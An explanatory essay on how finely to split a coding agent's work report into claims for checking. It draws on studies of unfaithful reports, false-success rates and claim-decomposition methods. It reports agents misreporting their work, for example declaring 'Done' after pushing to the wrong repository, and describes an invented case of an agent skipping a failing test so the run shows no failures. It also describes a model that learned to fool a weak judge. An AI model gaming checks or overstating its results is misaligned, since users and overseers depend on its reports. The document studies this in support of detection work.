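# How finely to split an AI agent's report of its work into claims for checking

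## What an agent's report claims and how claims are checked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, sends requests to other systems, and uses each result to choose its next step. When it stops, it usually writes the user a work report, which is a message about what it did and what resulted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts any checkable statement in such a report as a claim. A short report can contain one claim or a dozen, depending on how finely someone splits it. This choice, the granularity of the claims, affects what a check finds and what score the report gets.

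### Who relies on a work report

An agent's users are the most obvious people to rely on its report. Developers who hand a task to a coding agent seldom follow each action. Yang and colleagues describe developers coming back to a finished report and using it to decide what to review, accept or look into further. If nobody reads the code closely, the report may be the main reason to accept the work.

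Other agents also rely on reports. A long task can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two ways to handle this. An agent can write notes to a file and reread them after its context resets, or a lead agent can give parts of the job to sub-agents. Each sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and then return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent plans its next step from the summary without seeing the rest. A false sentence in the notes or the summary can therefore affect many later steps before anyone can catch it.

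Graders are programs or models that score an agent's work, either to evaluate the agent or to train it. A grader that accepts the agent's report without checking it rewards the wording. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this on simulated customer-service conversations, where an agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card while the database held no record of one. Five language models judged whether the agent had completed the task, each under five different prompts. On AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Confident closing language raised the judges' ratings whether or not the agent had completed the task, even though most of the judges had the full conversation, including tool results. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5,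 which are now old models, and newer ones may well do better.

### What to check it against

A claim can be checked against the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's tool calls, their results and its messages during the task, or against the final state of the files and systems the agent worked on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a booking agent that ends by telling the customer it has booked the flight. That message is in the trajectory, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database.

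Which of the two matters depends on the claim. "I ran the full test suite" describes a past action that may leave no mark on any file, so a checker can verify it only from the trajectory. "The tests pass" describes the current state of the code, which a test run from before the last edit doesn't establish. Often a checker needs both. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the user wanted changes delivered to a particular pull request (a proposal to merge one branch of code into another). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had done all this, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request had not changed. The test results alone would not have revealed the mistake.

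The same researchers sampled 435 reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

### Split, find evidence, give a verdict

The usual way to check a long text is to split it into claims, find the evidence that bears on each claim, and compare each claim with its evidence to give a verdict. The model or program that does the comparing is called the checker.

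The method in this form comes from work on generated biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, took 183 people with Wikipedia pages and had language models write a short life of each. Annotators broke every biography into atomic facts, short statements meant to hold a single piece of information, and other annotators labelled each relevant fact as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. The score is simply a share:

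factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58.3%. The researchers drew on earlier work that split sentences for fact verification. They split the output because long generated text mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict summarizes it poorly. They acknowledged that the score assumes every fact has equal weight and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports it. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well, but it is much less clear that work reports do, since "I renamed a variable" and "the payment service is live" would count the same.

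In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, an AI research lab, applied the same three steps to agents. It gave a language model a written procedure and ran it on about 8,600 real coding sessions. The model first collects the agent's statements about what it did, what works and what it verified, leaving out plans, questions and honest hedges. Next it searches the trajectory for evidence: tool output, exit codes (the numbers by which commands signal success or failure), and the agent's reasoning where it was recorded. Missing actions also count as evidence. If the agent wrote that the tests pass but the trajectory contains no test run, the claim has no support, even if the tests would have passed. A claim fails if the evidence contradicts it, or if it presents as verified something the agent never exercised or observed.

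The verdict step leaves room for judgement. In one session, an agent reported that a standard installation command had generated a file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, succeeded. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but their automatic checker, FaithDetector, rejected it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. The researchers also needed a third label, unresolved, for claims whose evidence was unavailable or inconclusive.

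There is some evidence that checking work reports claim by claim helps. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the records. Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had access to the same trajectories and was simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and the baseline caught 59.71%. The claims FaithDetector flagged were also more often unfaithful. However, FaithDetector also had a list of common reporting errors, so the improvement can't all be credited to splitting the report into claims.

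*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) treats combining the verdicts on individual claims as a separate stage. How the verdicts are combined affects how much the splitting matters. Transluce's procedure flags a session if even one claim fails, so adding true claims to the list cannot clear the agent. If the result is instead the share of claims that pass, every extra claim changes the total used to calculate it, and that total depends on the splitting method. On one set of ChatGPT answers, Hu and colleagues got an average of 5.05 claims per answer with one method and 8.69 with another.

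### An example with four possible splits

The following case is invented. A user asks an agent to get a project's failing tests to pass and to bring the documentation into line with the code. The agent finishes with this report:

"I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs."

Twelve tests had failed. The agent edited the code, and eleven now pass. It marked the twelfth so that the test runner skips it. A skipped test doesn't count as a failure, so the last run in the trajectory ends with no failures. The agent also correctly changed the only page of the docs that needed it.

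There are at least four ways to split that sentence:

1. One claim, the whole sentence.
2. Two claims, one for each clause: "I fixed the failing tests" and "I updated the docs".
3. Four claims, with act and outcome apart: the agent edited the code to fix the failing tests; the tests that had failed now pass; the agent edited the docs; the docs are now correct.
4. Thirteen claims: one for each of the twelve tests, and one for the docs page.

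If the score is the share of claims that are supported, these splits give different scores for the same sentence and the same work, because the one test that the agent did not fix makes a different fraction of the claims unsupported in each. The last split also uses the number twelve, which comes from the trajectory and not the report, so whoever splits the sentence that way has to look at the evidence first.

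The differences matter more once a score is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A per-claim reward is such a score, computed from the verdicts on separate claims. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), for example, is based on the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, with further terms for detail and relevance.

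It is not yet clear how well such rewards work. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, three of which score claims extracted from long answers. They trained all five from the same starting model and found that none improved on it significantly, except in two results on long answers. They gave Chen and colleagues' method only about a tenth of its published training, so that result in particular is provisional. All five methods also concern questions about the world, and none trains an agent on reports of its own actions.

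### Success, truth and omission

Three questions about a finished task are easy to confuse: whether the task succeeded, whether the report is true, and whether the report leaves out something the user needed to know.

An agent's success at a task doesn't determine whether its report is accurate. In the invented case, the task did not fully succeed, but the agent could have reported that accurately. Among 1,730 failed customer-service runs, Advani classed 753 as honest failures, where the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a human. An agent can also do good work and report it falsely. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly created four to-do files but then reported that the number of pending items had gone from six to fourteen, when there were ten.

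Rewarding an agent for finished work therefore does not, by itself, reward it for reporting honestly. Much current training of coding agents uses what *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls verifiable rewards, which come from programmatic results such as whether the code passes its tests. In the invented case, if the reward depended only on whether the last test run had failures, the agent would receive the full reward after skipping the twelfth test, whatever it then told the user.

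Training can keep the questions apart by giving each its own reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model first does a task and then writes a second output, a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The confession lists the task's objectives and whether the answer met each one. Admitting a failure does not reduce the reward the model earned on the task.

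In one experiment, a model was trained to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, with a weak model that counted badly as the judge. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse during training at spotting these failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100% with the same judge. This is encouraging, but counting words is a narrow task, and the researchers note that a confession with a fixed structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

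Whether the report leaves anything out is the hardest of the three questions for split-then-check to answer. The list of claims comes from the report, so it will lack anything the agent left out, however finely the report is split. Suppose the agent in the invented case had written "I fixed eleven of the twelve failing tests and updated the docs." Every claim would be true, but the user would still not know that the twelfth test was skipped. If the agent had added that it could not fix that test and had told the test runner to skip it, the report would be both true and complete on this point, though the task would be just as unfinished.

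Min and colleagues acknowledged this gap for biographies. Their score measures precision, so a model can raise it by stating fewer facts. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on a factuality reward alone, it learned to give shorter and less detailed answers. Transluce addresses part of the problem by treating some omissions as misreporting. Its procedure looks for errors, timeouts and failed commands in the tool output that the agent leaves out of its summary while claiming success. If the agent mentions the specific gap anywhere in the same message, even briefly, that item does not count against it.

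An agent under pressure to avoid false claims may also stop making useful ones. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places. It had done so in six, but had added only the supporting import for the seventh, a chart button. Withdrawing the whole statement would remove the error but also hide the six real additions. They suggest testing a reporting score on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully, and one that hedges too much. All three should receive the same task credit but different reporting scores.

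## How coarse claims hide partial falsehoods

Suppose a checker receives the invented report from earlier, "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs", as a single claim. Eleven of the twelve tests now pass, the agent told the test runner to skip the twelfth, and the docs are correct. If the checker marks the claim true, the skipped test goes unreported, and if it marks the claim false, it also rejects the parts that are accurate.

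A lenient checker passes a claim when most of the evidence fits it. Here it would find edits to the code, a test run with no failures and a corrected docs page, and it would pass the sentence despite the skipped test. A strict checker passes a claim only if every part is true. It would correctly fail the sentence, but it would also fail the same sentence from an agent that had touched neither the tests nor the docs, so the verdict gives no credit for the work that was done. The verdict also doesn't show where the error is, so the user still has to find out whether it is in the tests or the docs.

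Both problems get worse as claims get bigger. Suppose each part of a report is true 95% of the time, independently of the other parts. A claim with one part then passes a strict check 95% of the time, a claim with five parts 77% of the time, and a claim with ten parts 60% of the time, even though the agent's accuracy is the same. A lenient checker is more likely to pass a false part in a bigger claim, because one false part in ten is easier to miss than one in two. An agent that packs more into each sentence can therefore look worse or better than an equally accurate one, depending on whether the checker is strict or lenient.

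### Evidence for part of a claim

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) found the lenient failure when checking encyclopedic text. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, they trained a model to split sentences into claims and then examined the remaining checking errors. In one recurring error, the model left a multipart statement whole, and the checker found evidence for part of it but marked all of it as supported.

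In their example, a sentence from a generated biography says that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies. The evidence described him as a Fellow of the college who had received three high honours. Being a Fellow is not the same as having studied there, but the honours matched and the checker passed the sentence. If "Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons" had been a separate claim, the matching honours could not have counted as support for it. The researchers concede that the correct label for this sentence is debatable, and they don't count how often the error occurs.

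The same paper compares the new splitter with DyDecomp, an earlier system that determines whether to split a text and usually splits it very little, producing 1.66 claims on average. On a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot, checking with DyDecomp correctly passed 93.69% of the supported answers but caught only 8.02% of the unsupported ones. Checking with the new splitter, which produced about 31 claims per answer, caught 50% of the unsupported answers. Magomere and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of true and false statements in most unsupported answers. A search based on a broad claim is less likely to find the evidence against one part of it.

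With the finer splitter, however, the checker passed only 61.06% of the supported answers. Averaging the two rates gives 55.5% for the fine splitter and 50.9% for the coarse one, where guessing would give 50%, so the overall gain was small. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the researchers combined the claim scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down even among thirty good ones. The two systems also used different checkers, so claim size may not explain the whole difference.

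### What coding agents misreport

Biographies are only a stand-in for work reports. Yang and colleagues studied real work reports, starting with errors that users had complained about. Tang and colleagues had examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell.

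Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these annotations and traced them to the original transcripts in SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims. Two of the researchers independently coded the claims by comparing what the agent had reported with the request and the records of the work. For 56 claims, the records could not settle what had happened. The other 339 fell into four categories and eleven subtypes:

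| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Overstated completeness (110); behaviour promised under conditions the code doesn't handle (71); an intermediate result taken as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Outcomes of checks (21); actions taken (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) |
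| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version or state (12); wrong source (3) |

Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Coarse claims do the most harm in the category of overstated success, because real work often accompanies the false part. In one session, the agent raised a service's default limit on query results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which bypassed the new default. In another session, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A lenient checker could take the edit in the first case, or the successful test in the second, as support for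 the whole claim.

The 37.24% figure in the previous section comes from a different part of the study. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and ended up with 435 in-scope reports. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 had exactly one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers later tested their detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, nearly six per report. Many of the 62 reports with a single unfaithful claim therefore probably also contained several faithful ones. A strict verdict on the whole report would be the same for them as for the reports with three or more unfaithful claims.

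The category figures depend on users noticing errors and agents admitting them. Users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a wrong explanation of a bug, so 69.3% may be too high for reports in general. The prevalence figure doesn't have this problem, because the researchers sampled reports for it whether or not anyone had complained. But it may be too low, because claims that the researchers missed or left unresolved didn't count against a report.

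Both sets of figures also come from developers who were early adopters and chose to install a tool that logs their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which now has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code, and none comes from private company code. Sessions that developers abandoned may also be missing, which would leave out some of the worst failures.

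### Three partly true reports

Three sessions from the study show how the true and false parts fit together, and what kind of split would have separated them.

The first, case r6748, is the pull-request session from the previous section, where the agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository. The merge, the passing tests and the push were all real. But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and none of the work had reached that branch. The claim "the pull request now contains the merged changes" would have exposed the error, and a checker can test it by looking at the pull request. That claim comes from the user's request and can't be derived by splitting up the word "Done".

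The user saw that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. Because nobody had located the error, the agent first tried pushing to a different branch name, which changed nothing, and only later found that it had the wrong repository. Across the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out a misreport took a median of three further user turns (mean 4.29) and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time (mean 12.71). Some of that time went on finishing the work, so a more precise verdict would have saved only part of it.

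In case r7420, the task was to add a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form component and the backend, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place." However, the page also had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes. A split by location would have caught the error:

- The form component has the dropdown.
- The inline control for adding entries has the dropdown.
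- The inline control for editing entries has the dropdown.
- The project builds.

The second and third claims are false. The passing build supports only the fourth, but when all four are combined into one coarse claim, the build looks like evidence for all of them. Writing this list requires knowing that the inline controls exist, and nothing in the agent's report indicates that they do. Agents often overstate coverage like this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of incomplete file reviews.

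In case r4587, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The records contained a healthy result, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. Splitting the report at the "and" gives "the fix is deployed", which is false, and "production is healthy", which is true of the old version. This is the only one of the three reports where splitting by grammar comes close to isolating the error. Even here, a careless checker could accept the healthy result as evidence of deployment. A claim that specifies the version, such as "the running process includes the new fix", makes that mistake harder.

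### One verdict for the whole run

The coarsest claim is that the task is complete. Advani calls it "false success" when an agent makes this claim falsely, and measured how often this happens on two benchmarks.

The first, tau2-bench, is the source of the customer-service conversations in the previous section. A program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 ended in the wrong state. Advani counted one of these as a false success if the agent's last message claimed completion and contained no admission of failure. False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state of the system independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence is only 15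 false successes in one such domain.

On the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in apps such as email and payments, then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status and found that the agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. He excluded two agent designs that never reported failure, and the models were of GPT-4o's generation or older, so this isn't an estimate for current agents.

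Like any strict verdict on a large claim, these rates don't show how much of the claim was false. On tau2-bench, an agent fails the task whether it completes four of five requested changes or none. If it reports success, it counts as a false success in either case.

The language-model judges in the study also gave one verdict per run, either completed or not completed, with a level of confidence. Advani scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On tau2-bench, AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half.

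The best score on tau2-bench was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. That judge put about 36 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so lack of information about the task doesn't seem to have been the main problem. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of app calls, and sometimes the task instruction, and had to tell false successes from admitted failures. Their best score was about 0.54.

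The study is good evidence that whole-run verdicts from these judges were unreliable, but Advani didn't test whether splitting would have helped. The closest test was a prompt that told the judges to consider five questions before answering, such as whether the tool results showed any errors. Sonnet scored 0.576 with and without the questions. But the questions were the same for every task, and the judge still returned a single verdict, so the study provides little evidence about how much better the judges would have done claim by claim.

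*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 61 final reports from coding agents in a benchmark that required them to build or improve other agents. The audit compared each report with the agent's recorded actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. Forty reports asserted completion, and 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which asserted completion. Six of the nine were among the 42 reports about building a new agent, and three were among the 19 about improving an existing one.

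Several of the nine were close to the truth. One agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Another described improvements it had made in a later version, but that version was not the one selected for delivery. As with "deployed and healthy", the agents had done the work or run the test, but on a different version.

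None of the 21 more cautious reports was false, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small and weaker claims are harder to contradict. The 31 completion reports that survived the audit also need careful interpretation. When the task was to build a new agent, the delivered agents averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on cases that the builders had not seen. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not count such failures against a report about development testing. This rule is reasonable, but the checker has to choose how to read a claim as coarse as "complete", and a user who took it to mean "this will work on my cases" would have judged many of the same reports differently.

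### What coarse claims do well

Coarse claims take less work to check, because each claim needs its own search for evidence and its own call to the checker. This matters for an agent that writes hundreds of reports a day. In the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, splitting by the FActScore method gave an average of 22.92 claims per text, nearly fourteen times as many as DyDecomp.

A single score for a whole run can also help reviewers decide which reports to check more closely. Advani trained simple classifiers on the words in the tau2-bench conversations. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data, far above the language-model judges. If reviewers opened the 10% of conversations that one of these classifiers rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half the conversations the classifier flagged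 would be false alarms, and reviewers would still have to work out what was wrong with the rest. But the classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation and doesn't require splitting the report into claims.

Keeping a statement whole also preserves its context. In case r4587, "production is healthy" is true but leaves out whether the new fix is running, so "production is healthy with the new fix" is a better claim. A splitter that drops the qualification can turn a false report into a list of true claims.

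The best argument for coarse claims, I think, is that they can match what the user takes from the report.

A user who has asked for changes to a pull request takes "Done" to mean that the pull request has changed. In case r6748 it had not, and a strict checker that read "Done" this way would have caught the error with one claim. A splitter that listed only the agent's actions would have produced three claims: the agent merged the changes, the tests passed, and the agent pushed a branch. All three were true, so the report would have scored 100%. Splitting "Done" helps only if the list keeps the claim the user cared about, that the changes reached the pull request.

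## Atomic facts from encyclopedic text, and how splitting can go too far

Splitting coarse claims further can expose the errors they hide. Researchers who check encyclopedic text have split it into small claims for several years, and anyone who wants to split an agent's report will probably start from their rules. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) traces most current fact-checking pipelines back to FActScore, a method for checking generated biographies. FActScore's rules suit facts about people and places fairly well, but they favour ever smaller claims, and claims that are too small mislead the checker.

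### Three rules for splitting a sentence

In FActScore, Min and colleagues told a language model to break each sentence into "independent facts" and gave it worked examples. Kamoi and colleagues used a similar instruction in WiCE, a dataset from the same year for checking Wikipedia sentences against the documents they cite. WiCE allows larger claims, since its guidelines for reviewing splits include a claim that could be divided again and tell reviewers to ignore the problem.

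The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined an atomic fact as a property of one thing or a relation between things. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) combined this definition with ideas from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of sentences about events. Their rule, R-ND, limits each claim to one property of one thing or one relation between two things. They split 21 sentences by hand as examples for the model to follow. One sentence, about the birth of the actor Song Kang-ho, becomes five claims, including "Song Kang-ho was born" and "Gongju is in South Korea".

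The researchers applied all three rules to a GPT-4 sentence about the mathematician John Nash. GPT-4 wrote that Nash showed a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age, and that in 1948 he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in the subject from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

The WiCE rule gave four claims:

- Nash had a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age.
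- He earned his bachelor's degree in mathematics from the institute in 1948.
- He earned his master's degree in mathematics from the institute in 1948.
- The institute is now Carnegie Mellon University.

The FActScore rule produced nine claims. Two were about Nash's aptitude, one with his age and one without. The next three covered his bachelor's degree, his master's degree, and both degrees together. Three longer claims repeated "both degrees" and added first the institute, then its new name, then the year. The ninth gave only the institute's new name.

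R-ND also gave nine claims, but shorter ones. It had separate claims for the aptitude, the age at which it showed, each degree, the institute, its new name and the year. The last two claims both gave the year, one for each degree, so even this rule produced overlap. The researchers got twelve claims when they split the sentence by hand.

The worked examples seem to matter more than the instruction. When another prompt combined FActScore's examples with an instruction to split "as much as possible", the model produced the same nine claims about Nash.

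### How the rule changes the score

The table shows how many claims would still be true under each rule if GPT-4 had made either of two hypothetical errors about Nash. In the first, Nash actually earned both degrees in a different year than GPT-4 said. In the second, he never earned a master's degree.

| Rule | Claims | True if the year is wrong | True if there was no master's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
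| WiCE | 4 | 2 (50%) | 3 (75%) |
| FActScore | 9 | 8 (89%) | 4 (44%) |
| R-ND | 9 | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| By hand | 12 | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

Of the rules compared, FActScore's penalizes the wrong year least and the missing degree most. The year appears only in its longest claim, while the master's degree appears in five. The degree counts five times as much as the year because of the order in which the model happened to add details, not because anyone chose that weighting.

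Wanner and colleagues compared splitting methods on the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models, and changed nothing else. WiCE's rule gave an average of 20.2 claims per biography and an average factual precision of 33.0%. FActScore's gave 32.6 claims and 35.3%, and R-ND gave 43.5 claims and 33.0%.

WiCE and R-ND tie on average, but not for each model. ChatGPT's biographies scored 51.4% with WiCE's rule and 48.2% with R-ND. Those from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored 33.7% and 35.0%. ChatGPT's lead on the same texts is therefore 17.7 points with WiCE and 13.2 with R-ND. The choice of rule could also change the gap between two agents compared by the share of true claims in their reports.

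### DecompScore and its preference for small claims

The splitter can also lower a score by adding something the text never asserted, because the checker may count the addition as the writer's error. Even careful people make this kind of mistake. One of the hand-written R-ND examples dates the film *Parasite* to 2009, where the original sentence has 2019.

Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore to measure the quality of the split itself. A checker compares each claim with the sentence it came from, instead of with Wikipedia. DecompScore is the average number of claims per biography that pass this check:

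- WiCE: 20.0
- FActScore: 31.7
- R-ND: 42.3

On this basis, and after reading sample splits, the researchers preferred R-ND.

DecompScore is a count, so a splitter that replaces one good claim with two true halves gains a point, although the halves together contain no more information than the original. WiCE's four claims about Nash cover the whole sentence and earn four points, while FActScore's nine claims earn nine points even though several are repeats. The order reverses when the methods are ranked by the share of their claims that the original sentences supported, which was 98.1% for WiCE, 97.2% for FActScore and 96.0% for R-ND. Wanner and colleagues concede that nobody knows the ideal DecompScore for a given passage, so they also read the splits.

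Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objected that a model could get a very high score just by paraphrasing the same true claim again and again. Huang's alternative has three parts. Completeness is how well the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The third part, semantic entropy, measures how little the claims overlap. It puts claims that imply one another into the same group and computes

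semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four paraphrases of one claim form a single group and score 0. Four distinct claims score log 4, or about 1.39.

This removes the reward for repetition but keeps a preference for small claims, because eight distinct claims would score about 2.08. Huang intends this, to encourage claims that are numerous as well as distinct, so the other two parts have to limit that preference. In Huang's tests, a small Llama model had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but the original text supported only 10.81% of its claims.

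Splitting that scored well didn't make checking more accurate, either. Huang trained a splitter on the three measures and used it with seven existing fact-checkers. All seven were less accurate on split text than on unsplit text, and the best fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the drop to the rule for combining verdicts, which failed a text if any one of its claims failed.

### Lost context

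The most serious failure of fine splitting is that a false statement can break into true pieces. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography that says Quentin Tarantino, born in 1902, was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. This splits into three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential as a director. The first and third are true of the real Tarantino, so the sentence scores 67% even though it is false as a whole.

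Splitting can distort many statements in agent reports in the same way. Suppose an agent writes "The migration ran cleanly on the production database", when it had run the migration only on a test copy. The split claim "the migration ran cleanly" would pass, because the log from the test copy supports it. In the invented report used earlier, "I fixed the failing tests" could become "the agent fixed tests". The user would have understood the original to mean all twelve failing tests, but the split claim is true because the agent fixed eleven, so checking it would not reveal the skipped twelfth.

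Splitting can also lose conditions. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecast that net sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 matches growth in 2023. A bad split states the condition as a fact, claiming that growth in the two years is the same. In a work report, "the login page works if you set the API key" could similarly become "the API key is set". An honest agent would then fail a check on something it hadn't claimed.

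It is hard to know how common this is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which compares methods for estimating confidence, includes a manual check of 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. Those 13 include only claims that a reader could not interpret without more context, such as claims with an unexplained "he" or "it". "The migration ran cleanly" would not be counted, because a reader can understand it without knowing that an important detail was left out.

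Automatic quality checks may not catch the problem either. When Mitra and colleagues had a language model rate whether each claim carried enough context, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 for repetition.

### Empty claims

Some pieces of a split contain no information worth checking. One method that Wanner, Ebner and colleagues tested, which used a grammatical parser instead of worked examples, turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Magomere and colleagues found "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" in the output of FActScore's rule. A worked example in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported text, splits a caption about a motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors into pieces that include "the doors are paint". Even the hand-written examples for R-ND contain "He has a career" and "His music has been described."

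Split too finely, an agent's report would yield "the project has tests", "some tests were failing" and "the project has docs", which are all true whatever the agent did. The two-claim split of the invented report scores 50%, because the claim about the tests is false and the claim about the docs is true. Adding these three makes four claims out of five true and raises the score to 80%. A splitter can inflate the score this way by accident, which is a separate problem from an agent learning to do it on purpose for reward.

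Empty claims can also lower a score. The parser's claims had a factual precision of 24.1%, about eleven points below FActScore's. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues suspect this is partly because Wikipedia pages don't usually state that rights are civil. A trajectory is even less likely to state such things, so a checker that requires explicit evidence could fail an accurate report because of a trivial claim.

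### Overlapping claims

As the Nash table showed, overlapping claims can change a score. Mitra and colleagues point out that repeating one false claim three times can make a text that was mostly correct, except for that claim, more than half wrong.

Magomere and colleagues had three annotators judge splits without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's rule covered the original sentence as well as the best methods did, but it scored close to zero on uniqueness because it split nearly every sentence into claims that overlapped. It seems to achieve its coverage by stating the same things several times.

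A splitter in this style might divide the invented report into "I fixed the failing tests", "I updated the docs" and "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs". The skipped test makes the first and third claims false, so the score drops from 50% to 33%. If the splitter had repeated the docs claim instead, the score would have risen to 67%, with no change in the agent's work or its report.

Overlapping claims distort the score when it is the share of claims that pass. Mitra and colleagues failed a text if any of its claims failed, and under that rule repetition made little difference to the result.

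### Molecular facts

The natural way to repair lost context is to put it back into the claim. But each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong, and with enough of them the claim is coarse again. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, tried to define how much context is enough. One of their examples is a claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. With only the name to go on, a checker might confirm the claim from a page about a different Ann Jansson. They call a claim molecular if it meets two criteria:

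1. Decontextuality: the claim read alone has the same meaning, and is true under the same conditions, as it was in the original text. It therefore has to identify the people, things and events involved.
2. Minimality: among all the wordings that meet the first criterion, the claim uses the one that the largest number of evidence documents fully support. If E(m) is the set of documents that support wording m, the best m is the one that makes E(m) largest.

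"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does well on both. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more surely, but many documents about her don't mention her birthday, so they couldn't support the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett studied what happens when claims get too much context. They took 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers and had a language model rewrite each one to stand alone, using either a strict prompt or a looser one that let it add more context. They then looked for rewrites that contained a second claim. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018, which adds that the album is a compilation.

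For each of these, a language model wrote an article that supported everything in the original answer except the absorbed claim. In the example, the article would give the release date but leave out that the album was a compilation. If a checker accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite, the added context had made a supported claim look unsupported.

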